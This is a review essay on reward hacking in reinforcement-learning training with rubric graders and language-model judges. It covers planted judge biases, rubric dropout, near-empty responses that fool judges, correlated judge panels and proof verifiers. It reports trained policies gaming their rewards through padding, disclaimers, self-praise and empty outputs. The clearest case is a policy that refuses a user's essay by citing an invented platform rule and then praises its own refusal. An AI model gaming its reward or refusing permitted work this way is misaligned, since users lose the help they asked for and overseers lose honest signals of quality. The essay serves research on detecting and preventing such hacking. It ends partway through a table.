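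The measure works because the policy already writes well when given the criteria. On medical questions, the panel scored the untrained model 0.75 when the rubric was in its prompt, about twice the 0.379 that training reached without it. The policy doesn't have the rubric during training, so covering as many points as possible is a sensible way to include the ones the judge will check for.

Δ can show that the policy has stopped getting closer to meeting the rubric's criteria, but it can't show that the criteria are wrong. Under the strong judges, Δ kept rising until near the end of training, but the answers still had a serious fault.

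### When the rubric leaves something out

To look for faults the rubrics didn't cover, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three panel models compare responses without them. The comparison used 500 medical questions and set the model trained with the strong judge against the untrained one. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without them, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%, according to the paper's text. The paper's table gives slightly different figures, from which the preference for the untrained model, excluding ties, works out at 82% by majority vote and 85% where all three judges agreed.

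| Rating without the rubric (1–7) | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These judges were still instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A judge instructed to value thoroughness might have scored the trained model higher. But the trained model's answers did contain more false claims, and a patient could reasonably care about that regardless of the judges' instructions.

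The cause seems to be what the rubrics reward. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. It is easy to list facts that an answer should include, but impossible to list every way it might be false, bloated or irrelevant.

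Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. Nine each require a particular fact, and the tenth requires that the response contain no incorrect statements. A short response that includes four of the facts and makes no mistakes scores 5 out of 10. A longer one that includes seven facts and two false statements scores 7. If half the responses in a group are the short one and half are the long one, GRPO gives the long ones an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1. A third false statement would not lower the long response's score, because the response has already failed the only criterion about errors.

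The average medical answer from the strong-judge run grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can add a disclaimer to almost any medical answer without knowing more medicine.

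Among responses to the same question at different stages of training, those that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01). The extra length may therefore have added errors without making each claim less reliable. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with a more balanced rubric to test the cause.

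*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of how a rubric can encourage long answers. The question is at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation, and "between 1 and 4 years" would answer it. The rubric, from the same collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used, has 16 criteria. They require, among other things, a separate section on the upper age limit, a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, two names for the condition used at least twice each, and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Two other criteria require a brief, focused answer, which is hard to write while meeting the rest.

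Better judging reduced the decline in ratings but did not eliminate it. The rubric-free overall rating fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one in medicine, and by 1.65 and 0.31 in science. The medical model's rating also fell less on HealthBench questions, by 0.24, and the paper points out that HealthBench gives more weight to avoiding errors. That weighting doesn't explain the smaller fall, since neither the training rubrics nor the rubric-free judges used HealthBench's criteria.

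One possible remedy is to stop a response from making up for a serious error by covering more points. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. If a response fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more of them, its reward is zero. Additional criteria count only if the response passes this test. In the example with ten criteria, making accuracy essential would reduce the long response's reward from 0.7 to 0.

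Their system also checks responses with a program wherever it can. A language model extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a position in the image, and the program compares it with the target. The extracting model is not given the target, so it can't copy the right value by mistake. Training with the whole system led to average scores of 77.7 to 78.2 over 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for ordinary RLVR. The gain reflects several changes, so it doesn't show how much the rule about essential criteria contributed. For medical advice, the rule would still need a judge that can recognise a false statement.

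### Biases planted in a rubric judge

Real judges have many preferences at once, which makes it difficult to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one known preference at a time. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the response against the rubric, and another checks for an irrelevant feature. If the feature is present, the response gets a bonus of 0.5:

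$$r_{\text{train}} = r_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\,b$$

where b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise. The rubric score is not the true quality, because that judge has biases of its own, but it shows what the planted bonus changed. The bonus is large. It equals the rubric score that the researchers used as the threshold for a successful response.

They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The planted preferences were for certain words, a fixed format, blessings, and self-praise. The policy learned to get the bonus in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench, perhaps because the policy rarely produced them there to begin with.

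Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the step at which the training reward had moved away from the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. They then compared that step with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps of training, which measures whether the feature was associated with success. If a fifth of successful responses and a third of unsuccessful ones praised themselves, the odds of self-praise would be 0.25 and 0.5, and the odds ratio would be 0.5.

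| Training set | Feature rewarded | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Later benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

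The benchmark for the VerInstruct runs was IFBench, a test of instruction following. The untrained model scored 31.7, and a model trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8 and 47.4.

Within each training set, features that correlated with success from the start became common sooner. The policy was also learning to answer well, so it produced these features more often as it improved. The odds ratio is similar to Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage, and the pattern of damage is similar too. Self-praise took the longest to appear but lowered the benchmark score the most, to well below the untrained model's. With three runs per training set, these patterns are only suggestive.

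The worst case, the VerInstruct model, looked normal for more than 400 steps before self-praise took over, so a developer who monitored only the early part of the run could miss it. Some general benchmarks also did not reveal the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers, this model scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge shares some of the preferences that the model learned to satisfy.

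They also built a language-model agent that searches training logs for signs of hacking. It had access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early and late responses, proposed a shortcut the policy may have found, and estimated when the shortcut began. In five of the six hacked runs, its estimate was within 16 steps of the reference. In the sixth, it was 82 steps late to detect the fixed format, which spread slowly. Simpler monitors that examined reasoning traces one step at a time missed the hacking in three runs. Since all six runs contained hacking, this comparison does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

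### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried to make a faulty rubric harder to exploit by changing which criteria count. At each training step, their method randomly removes a fraction f of a question's criteria, keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. It uses the same reduced rubric for all 16 responses to the question so that they are compared fairly. The next time the question comes up, a different set of criteria counts. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds almost no overhead.

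The researchers compare it to dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the network doesn't depend on any single part. Suppose f is 0.5 and two responses each beat their group by 10 weighted points. One gets all 10 from a single criterion, so it keeps either 10 points or none. The other gets 1 point from each of ten criteria and usually keeps between 3 and 7. Both keep 5 points on average, but the first response's total varies about three times as much.

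This makes the reward for a trick noisier without removing it, and that noise tends to average out over a long training run. Yang and colleagues offer the argument only as intuition. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may matter more, because when the reduced rubric leaves out the criterion that a trick satisfies, the division scales up the remaining differences between responses, including real ones, to full-sized advantages.

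The experiments used three Qwen3 models, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge for testing. The tests were HealthBench-Hard for medicine and 368 questions from ResearchQA for science, each with its own criteria. The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, after hacking had begun.

| Model and field | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
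|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

With the full rubric, the 8B medical model eventually received 98% of the available reward on its training questions, but by then its test score from the stronger judge had fallen from a peak of 31.2 to an average of 28.2. In science, the responses late in training were mostly headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit. Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the 8B science model's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric.

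The improvement in science at 8B is fairly large, but the medical results are less certain because almost every setting had only one run. The exception was the 4B medical model with half the criteria dropped. One run averaged 26.2, above the 23.2 of the full-rubric run, but another averaged 23.1, which removed the apparent gain. With 60% of the criteria dropped, the 8B medical model averaged 27.7, below the full-rubric run, probably because too few criteria remained to represent a good answer.

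Stopping early would have achieved much of the same benefit. The best medical score at 8B was 31.2 with the full rubric and 31.5 with half of it dropped, and in science the best scores were 67.5 and 69.8. But a developer needs a stronger judge or a signal like Δ to know when the peak has passed. Dropout is more useful when neither is available.

Random dropping works less well when several criteria require nearly the same thing. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* defines a rubric as having independent criteria, but the rubric about nursemaid's elbow has three that state the upper age limit in different words. If each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a whole. They report gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over dropping criteria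 one by one, but the 2.8 comes from the second pair of 4B medical runs. In the first pair, dropping groups did worse by 1.1 points.

### Changing the rubric during training

POW3R, which Yang and colleagues tested for comparison, adjusts the weights during training to favour criteria on which the current responses differ. This should give the policy more to learn from, but it can also favour a criterion that the policy is starting to exploit. The 8B medical model trained this way averaged 27.0, compared with 28.2 with fixed weights. The training judge also accepted more criteria that the stronger judge rejected (42.2% compared with 40.4%). Yang and colleagues ran POW3R only once, using a simplified version without its smoothing over time.

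Dropping or reweighting criteria cannot add ones that are missing. Pitfalls are hard to write in advance because some failures appear only once the policy has begun to change. Mahmoud and colleagues describe other methods that address this by comparing pairs of responses during training to add criteria. In another project, developers added criteria against known tricks after models learned to write long, favourable evaluations of their own answers.

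New criteria could correct the imbalance towards completeness, but the judge would still have to apply them. In the medical rubrics, criteria that required the judge to check whether the response was true already carried 3.6% of the total weight. Under the strong judge, the share of these criteria that responses met rose only from 36.2% to 39.1%, while the rubric-free rating for factual correctness fell. Giving them more weight would strengthen the incentive to be accurate, but it would also increase the reward for any false statement the judge missed. Mahmoud and colleagues propose reweighting, targeted negative criteria and updated rubrics as next steps, but did not test them.

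## A language model as the judge of open-ended answers

Some requests don't suit a rubric. Nobody can list in advance what a good short story must contain, and a model trained on such a list would learn to write stories that meet the listed criteria, whether or not they are good. Developers can instead have a judge give each response one overall score, or compare two responses and pick the better one. Either method works for almost any request, but the reward depends on all of the judge's preferences, including those unrelated to quality.

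### Small judges trained to imitate a large one

Many developers now use judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues from Meta and Yale University tested whether these judges are safer to train on than ones that give a score immediately. They used one strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold" judge and counted its scores as the truth. The same model had been the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments.

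The gold judge gave scores from 0 to 9 to about 164,000 responses to many kinds of request. Liu and colleagues used these scores to train smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score, and then went through GRPO with the reward

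$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where s is the gold judge's score and ŝ is the smaller judge's. A judge that was two points off earned 0.95, and one that gave no valid score got −1. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish in the right format.

The researchers then used the smaller judges to train three instruction-tuned policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If a judge gave a probability of 60% to an 8 and 40% to a 9, the reward was 8.4. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps. The researchers kept the gold judge out of training and used it to score each policy's responses to 1,000 separate requests. If a policy had learned to exploit a smaller judge's mistakes, its gold score should have fallen.

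### An invented rule that earned top marks

The policies hacked non-reasoning judges of every size tested. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while their gold scores peaked and then dropped. Larger judges delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the drop, and neither did adding a KL penalty.

The results with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges looked much better because the gold scores also rose, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With a 1.7B reasoning judge, gold scores still declined, though less severely. When Liu and colleagues read the responses of the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge, they found that the policy had learned a trick.

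One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model refused, claiming that the platform's rules prohibited it from writing essays. It then wrote a marker that appeared to end the response, a comment praising the refusal as correct and clearly explained, and finally the supposed rules, which banned exactly what the user had requested. The researchers inspected 100 of this model's responses and found that it used the strategy consistently.

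The gold judge gave this refusal a 9. Its reasoning treated the invented rule as real, and refusal therefore as the right response, and described the text as containing nothing adversarial. The grading instructions already warned against such tricks because policies had used them in preliminary experiments. Liu and colleagues wrote more specific warnings, but the judge still failed to detect the trick.

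The trick also worked on a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model on the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the baseline, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). Its score on the benchmark's hard prompts was much lower, at 39.1%. The two Qwen policies did not do as well, so it is unclear from these results how often the trick will work on a different judge.

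Liu and colleagues also tried a judge that compared responses in pairs. The policy wrote eight responses to each request, and each response's reward was the share of its comparisons with the other seven that it won. Training took about six times as long, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses. The Llama policy trained this way scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, nearly matching o3 on both. Its responses added requirements to the user's request and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own, and this counted against the other response.

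### Why agreement with the gold judge was a poor guide

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each small judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 responses. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. They also trained several variants of the judges to find out what made the difference.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
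|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell after a peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | fell after a peak |
| 4B, reasoning learned by RL alone | 85.1 | fell after a peak |
| 8B, reasoning learned by RL alone | 86.0 | fell after a peak |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge, then RL | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge, then RL | 89.3 | kept rising |

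Policies hacked the judge with the highest agreement. The two 4B judges differed by less than one point in agreement, yet they led to opposite results. One problem is that the 738 test responses were written by other models and came from the same collection as the judges' training data. Few if any would have contained an invented rule, so a judge's tendency to reward invented rules would barely have affected its agreement score. During training, as in the rubric experiments, the policy could produce responses unlike those in such a fixed set.

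The small judge that learned to copy the gold judge's reasoning probably also copied its weaknesses, so a trick that fooled the small judge would fool the gold judge too. The other small judges had different weaknesses, and tricks that exploited those did not work on the gold judge. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning makes a small judge more effective. This is true if the goal is a high score from the gold judge, but the user asked for 350 words on good habits and received none.

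Longer reasoning by the judge helped in the same limited sense. Policies hacked 8B judges more severely when the judges wrote an average of only 43 tokens before scoring than when they wrote 200. Policies trained with judges that wrote nearly 1,000 tokens earned the highest gold scores.

Developers often evaluate a policy with a judge that was not used to train it. In this study, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 were both such judges, and the trick worked on both, although anyone who read a handful of the responses would have noticed it.

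A judge's accuracy, measured in advance, is more informative when the policy exploits the judge's ordinary mistakes. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics, using judges that saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy after 150 steps. AUC is the chance that the judge rated a right solution above a wrong one before the policy was trained.

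| Judge | AUC | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |

Across 12 pairs of policy and judge, policies tended to fool a judge less when its AUC was higher (a rank correlation of −0.69). The wrong answers that judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, the policy correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The policies already made mistakes like these before training, so a test on their early answers could measure how often a judge would miss them. That test could not have measured how a judge would react to an invented rule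 that no policy had written yet.

In a control that used true answers as the reward, the accuracy of a larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy rose by 5.4 points, while no judge produced a detectable gain. The 0.5B policy showed no clear improvement in 150 steps even with true answers, so its failure to improve under the judges is weak evidence about their quality. Its losses under the weaker judges are more informative, because training with true answers barely changed its accuracy.

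### Responses with almost nothing in them

Judges can also accept responses that have almost no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), as described by Gupta and Joshi, Zhao and colleagues gave judges responses that consisted of a single symbol or a stock opening with no solution after it. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them as correct, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. When the researchers trained a policy using a judge with this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs turned into the same stock opening.

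Policies can find this weakness on their own. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2026), Li, Wu and Liu trained policies on mathematics problems with a judge that answered only yes or no. Five of the ten runs collapsed. In most of these, the policy ended up giving empty responses, and this behavior became fixed within about 170 steps.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a way to predict which weakness a policy will exploit first. A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They therefore multiply the two rates by the number of responses per training step, N, and call the result the trick's exposure:

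$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot P(\text{policy writes it}) \cdot P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 2% of the policy's responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A trick that appears in 1% of responses and that the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The first should come to dominate the policy's responses sooner, although the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

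To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on data that included 14 kinds of near-empty response at different rates, then trained it with seven different judges. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model began to exploit one of these kinds of response. The first kind it exploited always had the highest exposure, but it was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. The model had been rewarded for that kind of response between 234 and 804 times before the exploitation began.

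The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers again poorly predicted whether policies would hack them. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's answers, but policies hacked it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was based on was 93.3% accurate, and a policy hacked it in only one of three runs. The more accurate judge accepted each of the two main tricks on more than 60% of problems, while the less accurate one accepted them on 13% and 37%.

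All the hacking occurred on hard problems, where a near-empty response that the judge accepts may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, which gives it a large advantage.

The main limitation is that the researchers planted the tricks. Before the fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained one, and policies trained without planted tricks exploited none in 300 steps. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, policies found near-empty responses without such help, so the risk seems to depend on how often a particular model outputs almost nothing or stops without answering.

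### Biases a judge can pass on

Most studies of judge bias give a judge fixed responses, change something irrelevant, and check whether its verdict changes. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-4B this way, with and without written reasoning. The figures show how consistent its verdicts were after each change.

| Change | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
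|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the two responses | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one of them | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Pad the worse response with extra words | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Reasoning made this judge less sensitive to all three changes, but padding still affected it the most.

The direction of the length bias depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared several judges on pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other. On a scale where positive values mean a preference for the longer version, two Gemini models and a Llama model scored between +0.24 and +0.44, GPT-4o scored −0.04, and a Claude model scored −0.12. When the shorter response had been cut off, all of the judges usually preferred the complete one. A developer therefore can't tell whether a judge favours long answers, or correct for it, without testing that judge.

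Length is also the bias with the best evidence that training passes it from the judge to the model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews studies in which models trained on preferences wrote longer and longer responses, and one in which training greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data. Much of this evidence comes from reward models and human preferences, so it supports the mechanism more than it shows how current judges behave. A policy doesn't always exploit length. In one of Wang's runs, wrong answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens and those that didn't averaged 183.

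Correcting for length has drawbacks too. Two methods that weakened the link between length and reward also made the reward model less accurate overall. Its failure rate more than doubled on requests for which people preferred the longer response.

Position bias is much less likely to affect the trained policy, because developers can randomise the order of the responses, as DeepSeek did for its helpfulness data.

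Judges may also prefer text written by themselves or by related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated this preference after accounting for length and for quality as rated by people. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own text, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own on at least one measure. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) looked for ways to reduce self-preference and examined two possible factors, the style of the responses and the data used to train the judge. These studies measured judges' ratings. They don't establish that a policy trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, for example, would start to write like GPT-4o, although training would reward it for doing so if the judge preferred its own text. Liu and colleagues used small judges that were Qwen3 models, and they avoided a Qwen3 model as the gold judge partly because of this possible bias.

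The evidence about confident tone is less direct. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines two related biases. Sentiment bias occurs when emotional tone changes a verdict that should depend on accuracy, and concreteness bias is a preference for specific details such as figures and technical terms. Work cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that fake references and rich formatting swayed both model judges and people. An answer with an invented statistic could therefore score higher than one that lists the figure as unknown.

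Wang, Hao and colleagues' rubric experiments provide the clearest evidence that something like confident tone can transfer. Policies learned to praise themselves when a judge secretly rewarded it, though that bias was planted and unusually strong. The Llama policy in the Meta and Yale study praised its own refusals without a planted bonus, but always alongside the invented rules, so we can't tell how much the praise contributed. Judges can also have political leanings, which matter most on questions where people disagree.

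### Nine judges and about two votes

Taking a vote among several judges can reduce the effect of one judge's bias, but this works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the mistakes of nine judges from seven model families differed. The judges classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the answer key.

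For any two judges, the correlation between their errors is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are always wrong on the same items. If φ is the average correlation over all pairs, then k judges are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

independent ones. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13 = 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

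The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). If the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, since people disagreed about many of the sentences. But the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two responses.

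Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that more accurate judges can share more of their errors. The errors of ten judges based on small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten judges equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. Three much stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes. Errors were about as closely correlated between companies as within one, so using a judge from a different company protects less against shared errors than it appears to.

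Effective votes measure the judges' independence, not their accuracy. A panel of six strong judges and five weaker ones had 3.83 effective votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

The same calculation applies when a developer averages judges' scores to produce a reward. If each judge's score has random errors with a standard deviation of 1, averaging three judges with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.58. If the errors have a correlation of 0.56, it falls only to 0.84. If all three judges add a point for impressive formatting, the average also rises by a point, and training will reinforce the formatting. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody had tested RL rewards produced by methods that account for correlation between judges.

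### The case for training on judges

Judges can still be useful as rewards if they are accurate enough. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved a policy, while training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made it worse. The judges in that study had a reference answer, which made their task easier than rating an essay.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), another Meta study from March 2026, describes a method for training more reliable judges. The method is called RLLM, for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. A model first learns to judge by reasoning about responses to problems for which its verdicts can be checked. It then compares several responses to each new prompt, and its verdicts become the policy's reward. The judge trains on the policy's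 own responses, which reduces the mismatch that made agreement a poor guide in the Meta and Yale study.

RLLM outperformed both ordinary reward models and rule-based checkers on mathematics and physics problems. A judge trained this way also produced better policies than gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model that was only prompted to judge. These results are fairly reassuring because the problems have reference answers. The study also reports gains on following instructions, but that evidence is weaker because there is no answer key, and a policy can raise its score by learning what the grader rewards without giving better answers.

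The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a related idea for its model Kimi K2 (2025). Its technical report describes a "self-critique" reward, in which the model writes several responses, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs against written principles. Moonshot kept training the critic on tasks with checkable answers so that the model's judgement would improve along with its responses. Some of the principles targeted known tricks by forbidding responses from opening with praise for the user or explaining why they were good answers.

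The principles discouraged disclaimers and favoured direct answers to prevent one kind of hacking. The report acknowledges that this might also bias the critic towards responses that sounded confident, even when a question was ambiguous.

Developers can also harden a judge by training it on responses that have fooled it. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, this reduced the average number of wrongly accepted responses during a run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judges. But when the researchers searched again, they found new strings that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge to reject solutions cut off near the start. It then accepted only 0.1% of near-empty responses, but they did not use it to train a policy.

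Blocking one trick may also lead a policy to exploit another. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked a trick with a simple rule and predicted from the exposures which other trick the policy would exploit first. Their predictions were correct in three of the four runs.

Changing the type of judge may help more. Gupta and Joshi report that judges that write out a verdict were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, while judges that only output a probability of correctness resisted them. A policy later hacked a written-verdict judge during training, but not a probability judge. This is in some tension with the Meta and Yale study, where reasoning judges had the advantage. But the tasks differ, and checking a mathematical answer against a reference leaves less room for persuasion than rating an essay.

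### When explaining a verdict makes it worse

Written reasoning helps a judge most when the judge can work out which response is correct. Jayarao and colleagues found that reasoning raised a Qwen3-4B judge's accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1% on comparisons involving mathematics and code, but only from 95.1% to 96.1% on ordinary conversation. On questions about safety, the judge was more accurate with a rubric and no reasoning (95.3%) than with reasoning and no rubric (87.7%).

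Judging creative writing depends much more on taste. For *LitBench* (2025), Fein and colleagues paired stories that people had written for the same Reddit prompt and used readers' votes to determine which story they preferred. The best judge without special training agreed with the readers on 73% of pairs, and judges trained on such pairs reached 78%. Judges that also learned to write a rationale for each verdict did worse than those that learned only to choose.

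One possible reason is that readers often can't explain why they liked a story. A model can write a plausible case for either story in a pair, praising one for its restraint or the other for its energy, and this argument may make its verdict less likely to match readers' preferences. A rationale can expose a mistake in mathematics, but a story has no steps to check in the same way.

Readers' votes also record only what was popular on one website, so even a judge that predicted them perfectly would reward a policy for writing what that audience tends to like. The policy could then stop writing the kinds of story that other readers would have chosen, as it could learn to always give the majority view when most reference answers express it.

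## Grading proofs and reasoning steps instead of final answers

A mathematical proof, unlike a story, is either valid or not, and a judge can check its steps. But it has no short answer to compare with a key. If a problem asks for a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, every response ends with that conclusion, even if one of its steps is false. The reward therefore has to depend on the reasoning. Developers can have a model grade the whole proof, have a model score each step, or require a formal proof that a computer can check.

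### Training a grader on expert scores

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to write and grade proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The researchers collected 17,503 problems, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or gap.

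DeepSeek used GRPO to train a verifier that writes an analysis of a proof and then gives it a score. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward for an analysis in the right format is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

A verifier rewarded for matching an expert's score can earn the reward for the wrong reasons, just as a model solving problems can reach the accepted answer through unsound reasoning. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the expert gives it 0. A verifier that misses this error but gives 0 because it objects to a valid step still earns the full reward.

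DeepSeek therefore trained a second grader, called a meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. It checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became R_score multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing a flaw can reduce the reward to zero.

The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's predicted scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also supplied the reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that get high ratings rather than better ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in judges that were rewarded when their critiques resembled human ones. Late in training, one judge repeated identical critiques, and its reward for resembling human critiques kept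 rising while its reward for correct verdicts fell.

### Rewarding a prover for assessing itself honestly

DeepSeek then trained a generator to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the reward. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the generator tended to call its proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. The company therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. Let s be the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the score the generator gives itself, and m the meta-verifier's rating of the generator's analysis. For a response in the right format,

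$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

The table shows the reward when m is 1.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
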